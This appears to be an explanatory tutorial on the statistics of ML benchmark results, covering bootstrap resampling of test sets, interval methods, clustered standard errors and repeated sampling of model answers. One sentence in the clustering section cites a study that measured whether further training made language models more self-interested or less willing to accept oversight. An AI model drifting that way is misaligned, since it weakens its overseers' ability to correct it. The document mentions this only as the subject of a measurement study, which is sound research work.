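# Comparing distributions of model performance: bootstrap resampling of test sets and statistical tests

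## What a test score estimates

A test score measures how well a machine learning model does on examples that were not used to train it. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts those weights using example data. Researchers hold some examples back as a test set. Each example in it, such as a question with a known answer or a photograph with a correct label, is a test item. A metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror et al., 2018) lists a dozen metrics commonly used for language tasks, including BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one.

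### The items as a sample

A developer whose model solved 855 of 1,000 arithmetic problems usually wants to know how well it will do on other arithmetic problems, and has little interest in those particular 1,000. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test items as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite population of items. A model's expected performance is its average score over that whole population, a fixed but unknown number. The test score estimates this number, much as a poll of 1,000 voters estimates opinion in a country.

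The assumption that past and future examples all come from one unchanging distribution is a simplification. Cho (2025) makes it in the lecture notes *Machine Learning*, conceding that it is false in practice but calling it a reasonable place to start. Benchmark designers also rarely draw items at random. According to *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, they often gather whatever existing material is convenient. The population behind such a test is whatever the same gathering process would produce if it continued, which can be narrower than the test's name suggests.

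Even a perfect estimate of expected performance can therefore mislead about the ability the test is named for. The same chapter describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose items come from a popular programming-tutorial site. The highest-scoring models are those whose training data included that site, so the scores are repeatable but reflect memory of particular solutions. A larger test set would not help, because it would only reduce the error in estimating performance on items of the same kind.

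Treating the items as a sample is also a choice. Someone who cares only about these 1,000 questions, say because they form a fixed list of checks, has no wider population in mind. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader set of similar questions. If a model always gives the same answers, one run of the test gives its benchmark accuracy exactly. Its generalized accuracy, which is another name for expected performance under this metric, remains uncertain, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when there is only weak evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy.

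### Two models on the same 1,000 items

Suppose that two models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 test items, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 790 | 65 | 855 |
| **A wrong** | 35 | 110 | 145 |
| **Total** | 825 | 175 | 1,000 |

A scores 85.5% and B scores 82.5% on the same 1,000 test items, a gap of 3 percentage points. Both models are right on 790 items and both are wrong on 110, so the gap comes entirely from the other 100. A alone is right on 65 of these and B alone on 35. The paired difference is A's score on an item minus B's score on the same item. It is +1 on 65 items, −1 on 35 and 0 on the other 900, so its average is 0.03, which equals the 3-point gap.

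A did better than B on these 1,000 items, and any further conclusion is an inference. A reader might infer that A will also beat B on new items of the same kind, that A's recipe is better than B's, or that A's type of network suits the task better than B's. These conclusions are about trained models, recipes and network types respectively, so each needs different evidence.

### Trained models, training procedures and model families

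A trained model is the fixed set of weights produced by one training run. A and B are trained models. A training procedure is an architecture (the layout of the network) together with fixed hyperparameters, data and optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment. The procedure yields a different trained model on each run because training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The random seed is the number that fixes those choices.

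Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, uses two products to show why the distinction matters. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier once and builds it into every unit, so it needs the most accurate single classifier it can find. A company that sells an email program with a junk-mail filter is in another position. The program keeps relearning from the messages that each user flags, so the company never sees the filters its customers will end up with. It has to choose the learning algorithm that usually produces good ones. (In this case the training data change from user to user as well, so the company's question is somewhat broader than one about a procedure with fixed data.)

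A model family is a still wider category, consisting of all the models that one architecture can yield over stated ranges of hyperparameters and seeds. A team that is choosing an architecture for a new task, and expects to tune it there, is comparing model families. The ranges are part of the definition, so an architecture with learning rates from a narrow band around a known good value is a different family from the same architecture with a band a thousand times wider.

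In practice, researchers seldom report on a whole family of models. They train several models, score each on a validation set, which is held-out data used to choose among them before testing, and run only the best one on the test set. The model with the best validation score out of n trained models is called the best-of-n. It is a single trained model, so comparing two best-of-n models answers a different question from comparing the families they came from.

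Published claims often use evidence about one of these objects to support a conclusion about another. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, distinguish a model, meaning one configuration of weights, from a learning approach, meaning the whole setup that produced it. They argue that a significance test on two models' test scores can only check whether one of those models is likely to do better across the whole data distribution. Yet evidence about a single model has been used to praise the approach behind it. The organisers of a 2017 shared task on sentence similarity called the winning team's model "the best overall system", and another group called the company Clarifai's winning entry in the 2013 ImageNet image-recognition challenge the "year's best approach".

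### Where the variation comes from

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) treats a benchmark score as one draw of a random variable. Repeating the experiment would give a somewhat different score, and the size of the difference depends on which parts the researcher repeats.

For a trained model, the main source of variation is which items were drawn for the test set. On another 1,000 items from the same population, A might have scored 84% or 87% without any change to the model. Dietterich points out that two classifiers with identical performance over the population can score differently on a particular test set, especially a small one. Many language models add a smaller source of variation by choosing their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Errors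 in the answer key also affect the score. If 2% of the items have random wrong labels, Dietterich's argument implies that no model can expect an error rate below 2%.

When a test score is used to evaluate a training procedure, it varies with the random seed as well as the test items. Rerunning the procedure that produced A with a new seed would give different weights and probably a different score on the same 1,000 items. Cho describes each training run as a draw from a probability distribution over weights. Bouthillier and colleagues count the initial weights, data order, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training), data augmentation (random alterations to the training examples), and the selection of the training data among the random choices. Dietterich treats the selection of the training data as a separate source of variation.

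When a test score is used to estimate the performance of a model family, it depends on the choice of hyperparameters as well as on the seed and the test items. That choice is partly arbitrary even when a program makes it. Grid search, which tries every combination on a list of settings, uses no random numbers, but Bouthillier and colleagues note that someone still has to choose the range and step size of the list.

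The phrase "distribution of performance" has three meanings. The first is the sampling distribution, the spread of scores that the trained model A, with its weights fixed, would get on many different test sets of 1,000 items. Because new test sets are expensive, researchers often approximate this with the second, a bootstrap distribution, by recomputing the metric on many test sets drawn with replacement from the original one. The third is the spread of scores across models trained by the same procedure with different seeds. Adding more test items would shrink the spread of A's own score toward zero, but the spread between training runs would remain.

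For a model family, the distribution of scores covers hyperparameter settings as well as seeds, and its shape depends on how often each setting is sampled. With the same architecture, a researcher who samples widely will train more poor models than one who samples near a known good setting. The distribution therefore means little without a statement of how the researcher chose the settings. One kind of distribution also cannot substitute for another. Recomputing A's score on ten thousand resampled test sets does not change A's weights, so the spread of those scores gives no information about how A would have scored if trained with a different seed.

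### Terms for uncertainty

The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate's sampling distribution, or roughly the typical distance between the estimate and its average over repeated experiments. For A's score of 85.5% on 1,000 independent items, it is about 1.1 percentage points.

A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%, provided the method's assumptions hold each time. For A's expected performance, the usual 95% interval runs from about 83.3% to 87.7%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* why this does not mean, as is commonly thought, that there is a 95% probability that A's expected performance lies in that range. This particular interval either contains the true value or does not. Assigning it a probability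 would require a prior distribution, which is a further assumption about how plausible the various values were before the test.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that a statistical test puts to the data, usually that there is no difference. For A and B it is that the two models have the same expected performance, so that an item on which only one of them is right is as likely to favour B as A. (Dror and colleagues use a one-sided version, in which A is no better than B.)

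The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. For the 100 items on which only one model is right, it is about 0.004, the probability that two equally good models would split them 65 to 35 or more unevenly, in either direction.

A p-value of 0.004 is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so, as Greenland and colleagues point out, it cannot also be the probability of that hypothesis. People often misread it as a 0.4% chance that models A and B are equally good, or a 99.6% chance that A is better. A small p-value also does not show which assumption failed. The models may really differ, the items may not be independent, or somebody may have run twenty comparisons and published the one with the smallest p-value.

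Training in statistics only partly prevents these misreadings. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found the errors in every group, including statisticians. In one of those studies, 80% of research methods teachers misjudged at least one of six true-or-false statements about a significant result.

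By convention, a result is significant if its p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05. A false positive, or type I error, is a test result that indicates a difference where none exists, such as a verdict that A is better than B when their expected performance is equal. A valid test with a threshold of 0.05 produces false positives in at most about 5% of comparisons between equally good models. This rate describes the test over many uses, and Greenland and colleagues warn against reading it as the chance that a particular significant result is wrong.

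Power is the probability that a statistical test detects a real difference of a given size. If A's expected performance were 3 points higher than B's, power would be the share of fresh 1,000-item test sets on which the statistical test gave a significant result.

Most simple calculations of these quantities assume that the items are independent draws. Test items that share a source, such as questions about one passage, form a cluster. If the 1,000 items were ten questions on each of 100 passages, they would usually carry less information than 1,000 unrelated questions, and the standard error of 1.1 points would be too small.

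The p-value of 0.004 also applies only to a null hypothesis about two fixed sets of weights. Dietterich's null hypothesis for learning algorithms is instead that two algorithms have the same error rate on average over randomly drawn training sets and test items. One run of each algorithm can't show how much the results vary from run to run. Treating the 0.004 as evidence about the procedures that produced A and B therefore risks a false positive caused by a lucky seed.

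## Resampling a test set to get a distribution of scores

The bootstrap estimates the sampling distribution of model A's score from the one test set a developer already has. Efron (1979) introduced it in *Bootstrap Methods* as a general way to estimate how a statistic would vary from sample to sample when the population is unknown.

1. Run A once on all 1,000 items and store the result for each item, which here means 855 ones and 145 zeros.
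2. Draw 1,000 items at random from the test set with replacement, so that the same item can come up more than once. The result is a bootstrap sample, or resample.
3. Compute the metric on the resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (B times, where B is often 10,000) and keep every score.
5. Read off the spread. The standard deviation of the B scores estimates the standard error, and the range holding the middle 95% of them is a simple confidence interval.

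The B scores make up the bootstrap distribution. Every step after the first uses only the stored results, so there is no need to retrain A or run it again. Ten thousand repetitions therefore take almost no time or money, even if the original run was slow and expensive.

The items have to be drawn with replacement. Drawing 1,000 items from 1,000 without replacement would only shuffle them, as *The use of bootstrap methods for analysing health-related quality of life outcomes* points out, so the score would be 85.5% every time. With replacement, a typical resample contains about 632 of the original 1,000 items, some of them more than once, so one resample might score 84.7% and the next 86.2%.

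### The sample as a stand-in for the population

Efron's idea was to treat the sample as if it were the population. The real population of items is unknown and can't be sampled, so the bootstrap draws from an estimate of it, in which each of the 1,000 test items has probability 1/1,000. If this estimate matched the real population exactly, the resampled scores would vary around 85.5% just as real test scores vary around A's expected performance.

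Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes the bootstrap as an extension of the familiar practice of replacing an unknown quantity in a formula with an estimate. The bootstrap replaces the whole population with an estimate. The resamples are used only to measure how accurate the original estimate is, not as extra data, though Hesterberg notes that some people distrust the method because it seems to create data out of nothing. An ordinary standard-error formula also uses the data twice, once for the estimate and once for its error.

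The substitution works for A because the spread of a score is much less sensitive to mistakes about the population than the score itself is. If A's expected performance were really 84%, the test set would overstate it by 1.5 points. The true standard error would be 1.16 points, and the bootstrap estimate of 1.11 would be off by only about 4%.

### What the bootstrap distribution describes

A's bootstrap distribution centres on the observed score of 85.5%, not on A's expected performance, which remains unknown. The average of the bootstrap scores is therefore no better an estimate than the original score, and Hesterberg warns that for a biased metric the average has about twice the bias. The bootstrap distribution is useful because its width and shape estimate those of the sampling distribution.

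Every resample reuses answers from the same weights, so the bootstrap spread does not include variation between training runs. But if A chooses its words partly at random, some of the stored ones and zeros are due to chance, and the spread includes that randomness as well as the variation from which items were in the test.

The bootstrap distribution also does not give the probability of each possible true value, which would again require a prior distribution. With a prior that treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, Bayes' rule gives a 95% range, called a credible interval, of about 83.2% to 87.5% for A. This is close to the bootstrap interval because the 1,000 items affect the result much more than the prior does. On a very small test, the two intervals can differ widely.

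### More resamples or more items

A bootstrap result has error from the chance selection of items in the test set and from the chance selection of resamples. The second kind is called Monte Carlo error, and it is the only one that shrinks as the number of resamples, B, increases.

The recommended number of resamples, B, has risen as computers have become faster. Hesterberg reports that a 1993 textbook by Efron and Robert Tibshirani considered 200 resamples, or even 25, enough for a standard error and 1,000 enough for a confidence interval. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, used about 2,000 for intervals. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use, because two people analysing the same data should not reach different conclusions just from drawing different resamples. The ends of a 95% interval depend on the outer 2.5% of the distribution on each side, where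 few resamples fall. It takes about 15,000 resamples to be 95% sure that the simulated tail holds between 2.25% and 2.75% of the true distribution.

The ends of model A's interval would typically shift by about 0.09 points between bootstrap runs with 1,000 resamples, and by about 0.03 points with 10,000. Both shifts are small compared with the interval's half-width of 2.2 points. As the number of resamples grows, the estimated standard error would converge to 1.11 points, because it depends on A's accuracy and the number of test items, which is 1,000 here. Halving the standard error would take 4,000 items.

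Drawing 4,000 items per resample from the original 1,000 would give a standard error of about 0.56 points. Hesterberg allows this as a way to forecast how precise a larger test would be, but an interval computed this way would be too narrow for the existing 1,000-item test.

### Four kinds of interval

Several methods turn a bootstrap distribution into a confidence interval. They give almost the same interval when the test set is large and the distribution is symmetrical, but they differ in how they handle bias and skew. In the definitions below, s is the observed score, and L and U are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled scores.

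The percentile interval runs from L to U. It needs no further calculation, and it stays within the range of possible scores because every resampled score is itself possible. It also gives consistent results when the scale changes, so the interval for the logarithm of a score is the logarithm of the interval for the score. The usual formula of s plus or minus 1.96 standard errors does not have this property. However, the percentile interval only partly corrects for skew, and it counts any bias twice, once in the original score and again in the resampling.

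The basic interval, which Hesterberg calls the reverse percentile interval, runs from 2s − U to 2s − L. It assumes that the resampled scores differ from s in the same way that s differs from the true value. It handles a constant bias correctly, but with a skewed distribution it extends too far on one side and not far enough on the other. Hesterberg advises against using it in practice.

Suppose a model gets 97 of 100 items right. The percentile interval is 93% to 100%, and the basic interval, its reflection around 97%, is 94% to 101%. The basic interval includes an impossible score, and the percentile interval includes 100%, which cannot be the expected accuracy of a model that has made three mistakes. A better interval would extend further down and less far up, because the standard error changes with the true accuracy. If the true accuracy were 91.5%, the standard error on 100 items would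 be 2.8 points, and a score of 97% would be about two standard errors above the true accuracy, which is just plausible. If the true accuracy were 99.5%, the standard error would be 0.7 points, and 97% would be more than three standard errors below the true accuracy.

The studentised interval, or bootstrap-t, corrects for this changing standard error. For each resample, the program computes the score s*, its standard error SE*, and the ratio t* = (s* − s) / SE*, where s is the score on the original test set. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t* replace the fixed values of −1.96 and 1.96. The interval runs from s minus the upper percentile times SE to s minus the lower percentile times SE, where SE is the standard error from the original test set. If no formula exists for SE*, each resample must itself be resampled, so 10,000 resamples with 100 inner resamples each would take about a million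 calculations of the metric.

DiCiccio and Efron warn that the studentised method can be unstable and produce very long intervals. This can happen when items are scored right or wrong. If a model gets 19 of 20 items right, about 36% of resamples contain no mistakes. Those resamples have a standard error of zero, so computing t* requires dividing by zero and the method breaks down.

The BCa interval (for bias-corrected and accelerated) keeps the percentile method but changes which percentiles to read. It uses two numbers. The bias correction z₀ comes from the share of resampled scores that fall below s, and is zero if that share is exactly half. The acceleration a measures how quickly the standard error changes as the true value changes. It comes from the skew in how much each item influences the score, which a program can find by leaving out one item at a time. Where the percentile interval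 would use a point z on the normal curve (−1.96 for the lower end, 1.96 for the upper), the BCa interval uses

z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)),

and converts the result back to a percentile. With a and z₀ both zero, this is the percentile interval.

The adjustment can be large. DiCiccio and Efron computed a 90% interval for a measure of variation in blood-cell counts from 20 patients with HIV. BCa used roughly the 16th and 99.5th percentiles of the resampled values, whereas the plain percentile method would have used the 5th and 95th. For A the adjustment is tiny because both numbers are about −0.01. BCa uses roughly the 2.2nd and 97.1st percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. All four intervals for A agree to within about 0.2 points at each end.

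### How often the intervals contain the true value

The coverage of an interval method is the share of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true value. Hesterberg measured coverage by simulation, drawing samples from an exponential population, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones. A 95% interval should miss the true value 2.5% of the time on each side. Hesterberg counted a method as reasonably accurate if it missed between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time on each side, and found the sample size each method needed to meet that standard.

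| Method | Sample size needed |
|---|---|
| Studentised bootstrap | 101 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 2,383 |
| Ordinary t formula | 4,815 |
| Basic bootstrap | more than 8,000 |

The differences are so large because the methods improve at different rates. The one-sided errors of the percentile, basic and ordinary formula intervals shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving them takes four times as many items. The errors of the studentised interval shrink in proportion to 1/n, so halving them takes twice as many. BCa, which was not in this simulation, also has the 1/n rate in theory. The gain from the faster methods can be modest in practice. DiCiccio and Efron note that the better methods have a less striking advantage in small samples when the analyst assumes nothing about the shape of the population, as with test items.

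The exponential distribution has a skewness of 2, and A's column of 855 ones and 145 zeros is about equally skewed in the other direction, with a skewness of about −2. Hesterberg's approximation for the ordinary formula implies that A's 95% interval would lie entirely above the true value about 3% of the time and entirely below it about 2% of the time. The total is still close to 5%, so the interval is sound for most purposes, though slightly too favourable to A.

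### When a formula is enough

For a plain average such as accuracy, a formula gives nearly the same result as the bootstrap. Each draw has an 85.5% chance of landing on an item that A got right, so the number of right answers in a resample follows a binomial distribution. Efron used this case as the simplest example and calculated the spread without random draws. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed accuracy and n is the number of items. For A this is √(0.855 × 0.145 / 1,000), or 1.11 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 83.3% to 87.7%, which matches the percentile bootstrap interval to within about a tenth of a point.

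Miller concludes that most evaluations of language models do not need the bootstrap, although it is common practice and OpenAI's evaluation software uses it. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores with finite variance is approximately normally distributed, whatever the distribution of the individual scores. The standard error formula is therefore enough for any average over a large number of questions. Miller makes an exception for complicated sampling schemes or estimators.

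Metrics that are not averages over items fall under that exception. The usual example is F1, which measures how well a model finds the positive items in a test set, such as the spam in a collection of messages. Precision is the share of flagged items that are positive, and recall is the share of positive items that the model flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of positives flagged, FP the number of negatives flagged and FN the number of positives missed.

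Suppose a spam filter classifies 1,000 messages, of which 100 are spam. It catches 80, misses 20 and wrongly flags 40 others, so its F1 is 160/220, or 72.7%. Putting 72.7% and 1,000 into the accuracy formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points. The correct figure is about 3.4 points, because F1 excludes the 860 ordinary messages that the filter correctly left unflagged and depends only on the other 140. The bootstrap accounts for this automatically. It resamples all 1,000 messages many times and recomputes F1 from the new TP, FP and FN counts each time, which gives an interval of roughly 66% to 79%.

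On some question-answering tests, F1 is an ordinary average. Each answer gets its own F1 based on how many words it shares with the reference answer, and the test score is the mean of these. Miller's general formula, which uses the variance of the individual scores, applies to such tests. The accuracy formula gives intervals that are too wide, because scores between 0 and 1 vary less than zeros and ones with the same average. Miller found that Meta's 2024 technical report on its Llama 3 language models had mistakenly used the accuracy formula for F1 scores of this kind.

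BLEU and AUC are not averages of independent per-item scores. BLEU adds up the matching word sequences over a whole set of translations before taking ratios, so there is no score per sentence to average. AUC is the share of all pairs of one positive and one negative item in which the model gave the positive item the higher score. Each item belongs to many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Mathematicians can derive an approximate formula for each such metric, but the bootstrap needs only a program that computes the metric. Efron and Tibshirani's *Bootstrap Methods for Standard Errors, Confidence Intervals, and Other Measures* reviews its use beyond simple averages, including for regression models and time series.

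Hesterberg shows that the bootstrap works poorly for a statistic that depends on only a few data points, such as the median of a small sample, and fails altogether for the largest value in a sample. The failure for the largest value matters when researchers report the best of several models.

### Small tests and perfect scores

Hesterberg considers the bootstrap better suited to large samples than small ones, contrary to its reputation. A small sample may represent its population badly, and resampling cannot add items that the sample lacks. Bootstrap distributions also tend to be slightly too narrow, by a factor of √((n − 1)/n) for an average. The difference is negligible at 1,000 items and about 5% at 10. The percentile interval does not correct for this or for uncertainty in the estimated spread. Even for a bell-shaped population, a nominal 95% interval from 10 data points misses the true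 value nearly 5% of the time on each side, about twice as often as it should.

Small tests are common in current AI evaluation because difficult questions with reliable answers are expensive to write. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) give the examples of a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a benchmark of 75 machine-learning contests. To test interval methods, they drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, then simulated 200 tests for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). Because they knew the true accuracies, they could count how often each method's intervals contained them.

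Both the closed formula and the percentile bootstrap, with 10,000 resamples per test, produced intervals that contained the true accuracy less often than stated. At 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The shortfall was larger on smaller tests. These figures are averages over all true accuracies. The formula generally does worst near 0% and 100%, so its coverage would have been better for a model with middling accuracy. The study did not include studentised or BCa intervals.

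Two other methods came close to the stated coverage at every size. The first is the Bayesian interval with a prior that treats all accuracies as equally plausible. The main simulation favoured this interval by drawing true accuracies in the same way, but in further simulations with other ranges of accuracy it generally still did at least as well as the formula. The second is the Wilson interval, which uses no prior. It contains every true accuracy that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from that true accuracy instead of the observed score. For the model with 97 right out of 100, it runs from 91.5% to 99.0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either interval over the formula, arguing that they do no worse on large tests and that it is hard to know in advance whether a test is large enough for the formula. For model A, the Wilson interval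 is 83.2% to 87.5%, almost the same as before.

They also simulated F1, with the true proportions of hits, misses and false alarms chosen at random. On tests of up to 100 items, the bootstrap intervals again contained the true value too rarely, and a Bayesian interval based on the four confusion-matrix counts did much better. The bootstrap is therefore convenient for complicated metrics but still unreliable on small samples. F1 can also be uncertain on a large test if few of the items are positive. If only 10 of 1,000 messages are spam, recall is as uncertain as it would be on a 10-item test.

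In the extreme case where a model gets all 20 items right, every resample also consists of 20 right answers. The bootstrap standard error is then zero, and the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100% however many resamples the computer draws. The closed formula also gives a standard error of zero, because 1 − p is zero. Yet a model with an expected performance of 90% would get all 20 right about 12% of the time. The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 is 83.9% to 100%. The bootstrap and the closed formula fail in the same way when a model gets every item wrong, which is quite possible on a new and very difficult benchmark.

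The closed formula also gives an upper limit above 100% when a score is high but not perfect. This happens above about 84% on a 20-item test, but only above about 99.6% on a 1,000-item test. Bowyer and colleagues found both impossible limits and zero-width intervals when they applied the formula to a 20-question test of how well language models use software tools.

A large test set can also have the problems of a small one if the resampling divides it into small groups. The general rule is to draw resamples the same way the original items were drawn. This means drawing whole clusters when items come in clusters, and drawing the same number from each category as the test set does when that number is fixed. Hesterberg once taught the method to staff at a British government department whose welfare fraud survey had only two people in each category. Resampling within categories of two makes the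 standard error about 29% too small, however many categories there are. Bowyer and colleagues described FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, as having around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. One remedy is to draw one fewer item from each category than it contains. There is no remedy for a category with a single item, since one item gives no information about how much the scores in that category vary.

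## When test items are not independent draws

A bootstrap should copy the way the test's makers drew the original items, so it has to resample the unit they drew independently. If the 1,000 items that models A and B answered were ten questions on each of 100 passages, that unit would be the passage, because a new version of the test would have new passages as well as new questions.

A resample of single items leaves out any given question about 37% of the time, but it leaves out all ten questions on a given passage only about once in 23,000 times. Nearly every resample would therefore include all 100 passages, and the resampled scores would hardly reflect the luck of which passages are in the test. If A scores much lower on some passages than on others, its score would vary more between tests with different passages than between resamples, and its confidence interval would be too narrow.

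### Clusters of related items

Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a formula from the social sciences, for tests whose questions come in groups:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )

Here s_ic is the score on question i of cluster c, s̄ is the average score and n is the total number of questions. For each cluster, the formula adds up the scores' deviations from the average, then squares the total. If A's scores within a passage are unrelated, the positive and negative deviations partly cancel, and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error of 1.1 points. If the ten scores on a passage are always the same, nothing cancels, so the test carries as much information as 100 single questions and the standard error is about 3.5 points.

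In 2024 Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each grade-school maths problem in ten languages.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
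| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Because precision depends on the square root of the number of items, a ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. The ratio depends on how many questions share a cluster and how closely their scores agree. RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage, so its ratio could not be very large.

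A comparison of two models uses the same formula, with the paired differences in place of the scores. The adjustment can be smaller than for a single score, because a passage that is hard for both models lowers both scores and largely cancels in the difference. It can still change a conclusion. The standard error of the 3-point gap between A and B is about 1.0 point if the items are independent. If clustering raised it by the MGSM ratio, to about 1.9 points, the 95% interval for the gap would run from −0.7 to 6.7 points, which includes zero.

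The cluster bootstrap reaches much the same result by simulation. The program draws 100 passages with replacement, includes all ten questions each time a passage is drawn, and recomputes the score. A typical resample leaves out about 37 of the passages. If passages have different numbers of questions, the total varies between resamples, so the program divides by the total in each one. It should not also redraw the questions within each chosen passage, because the differences between passage scores already include chance variation among the questions, and redrawing them would count that variation twice.

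Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used this approach to check whether further training had made two small models more self-interested or less willing to accept oversight. For each trait, Kaplan wrote 30 questions and six paraphrases of each, making 180 prompts. Because answers to paraphrases of one question tend to agree, Kaplan resampled the 30 questions rather than the 180 prompts.

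Clusters can also come from the way a test is run. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale*, Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales (2026) evaluated a model that labels the grammar in language learners' sentences, five per call. The model's labels for one sentence may affect its labels for the others in the same call, so Celikik et al. resampled whole batches of five.

How far to trust the result depends on the number of clusters rather than the number of items. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) resamples families of related tasks to reanalyse data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In the older of METR's two data releases, the tasks available for one model came from only five families. With five clusters, the bootstrap standard error is about 11% too small.

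### Several answers to the same item

Because a model's answer to a question can change from one attempt to the next, evaluators often ask each question several times. Let x_i be the probability that the model answers item i correctly. The variance of a single right-or-wrong score is then the sum of two parts:

total variance = variance of x_i across items + average of x_i(1 − x_i)

The item part measures how much the items differ in difficulty for this model, and the answer part measures how inconsistent the model is on a given item.

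One answer per item cannot separate the variance between items from the variance across repeated answers to the same item. A's accuracy of 85.5% fixes only their total, at 0.855 × 0.145, or 0.124. The total would be the same whether A always got the same 855 items right or had an 85.5% chance on every item. Asking each question a hundred times would leave the standard error at 1.1 points in the first case and reduce it to 0.11 points in the second.

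Miller considers an intermediate case in which x_i is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The item part of the variance is then 1/12 and the answer part is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Averaging K answers per item divides only the answer part by K, so the variance becomes 1/12 + 1/(6K), which is (1 + 2/K)/3 of its value with one answer. That fraction is two thirds with two answers per item and a half with four. It can't fall below a third because more answers don't reduce the item part.

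A common mistake is to treat all the answers as separate items. With 1,000 items and ten answers each, this means putting 10,000 into the standard error formula. In Miller's example the results, in percentage points, would be as follows:

| Answers per item | Correct standard error | Standard error from pooling all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
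| 100 | 0.92 | 0.16 |

The pooled figure shrinks toward zero as answers are added, even though repeating the same 1,000 questions cannot reveal how the model does on every other question. The ten answers to one item are a cluster, so the remedy is the same as for passages. The evaluator averages the answers to each item and treats the 1,000 averages as the data, or resamples items and keeps all the answers to each. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) resamples tasks rather than attempts because attempts at one task share its goal, tools and environment.

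Miller advises against trying to remove answer noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. In the evenly spread example with true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero would make the model always give its likelier answer. Every x_i would become 0 or 1, and the item part would rise from 1/12 to 1/4. The total would stay the same, but averaging repeated answers could no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the score. For multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning, it is better to read off the probability the model assigns to the correct choice, which gives x_i directly.

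Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts for more than 100,000 pairs of models. When Wang compared two models on the same questions, the part due to randomness in their answers was usually larger than the part due to the choice of questions. This makes sense because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the effect of difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, while the randomness in their answers does not. On 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half of that due to answer randomness. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimated that averaging over many answers would cut the standard error of a typical paired difference from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

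These proportions depend on the setting. On one coding test, most of the noise came from the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, while the total stayed similar, much as Miller's example predicts. Wang's data cover only tests whose answers are marked right or wrong, and Wang did not correct for clusters.

When each item has only a few answers, the variance of the item averages overstates the item part, because the averages still contain some answer noise. In Miller's example, with five answers per item, this variance would be 1/12 + 1/30, which is 40% larger than the true item part of 1/12. Adding more items would not remove the excess. Wang's method estimates the excess from the variation among the answers to each item and subtracts it. Without this correction, Wang's estimates for the mathematics problems had a typical error of 70% even with 2,000 resampled questions.

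Some evaluators make the opposite mistake to pooling by running the whole test several times and reporting the spread of the scores, which leaves out the variation due to the choice of items. If A always gave the same answers, the interval would have zero width. Wang criticises the 2026 paper that introduced Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line, for calculating its intervals this way. The method is appropriate only for estimating what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions.

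NIST also shows that tests with the same average score can differ in how much results vary between repeated answers to one question and how much they vary between questions. The models it tested averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. Their answers to any one question were more consistent on the table problems than on the logic problems, but their performance varied more across the table questions. Repeating questions would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more.

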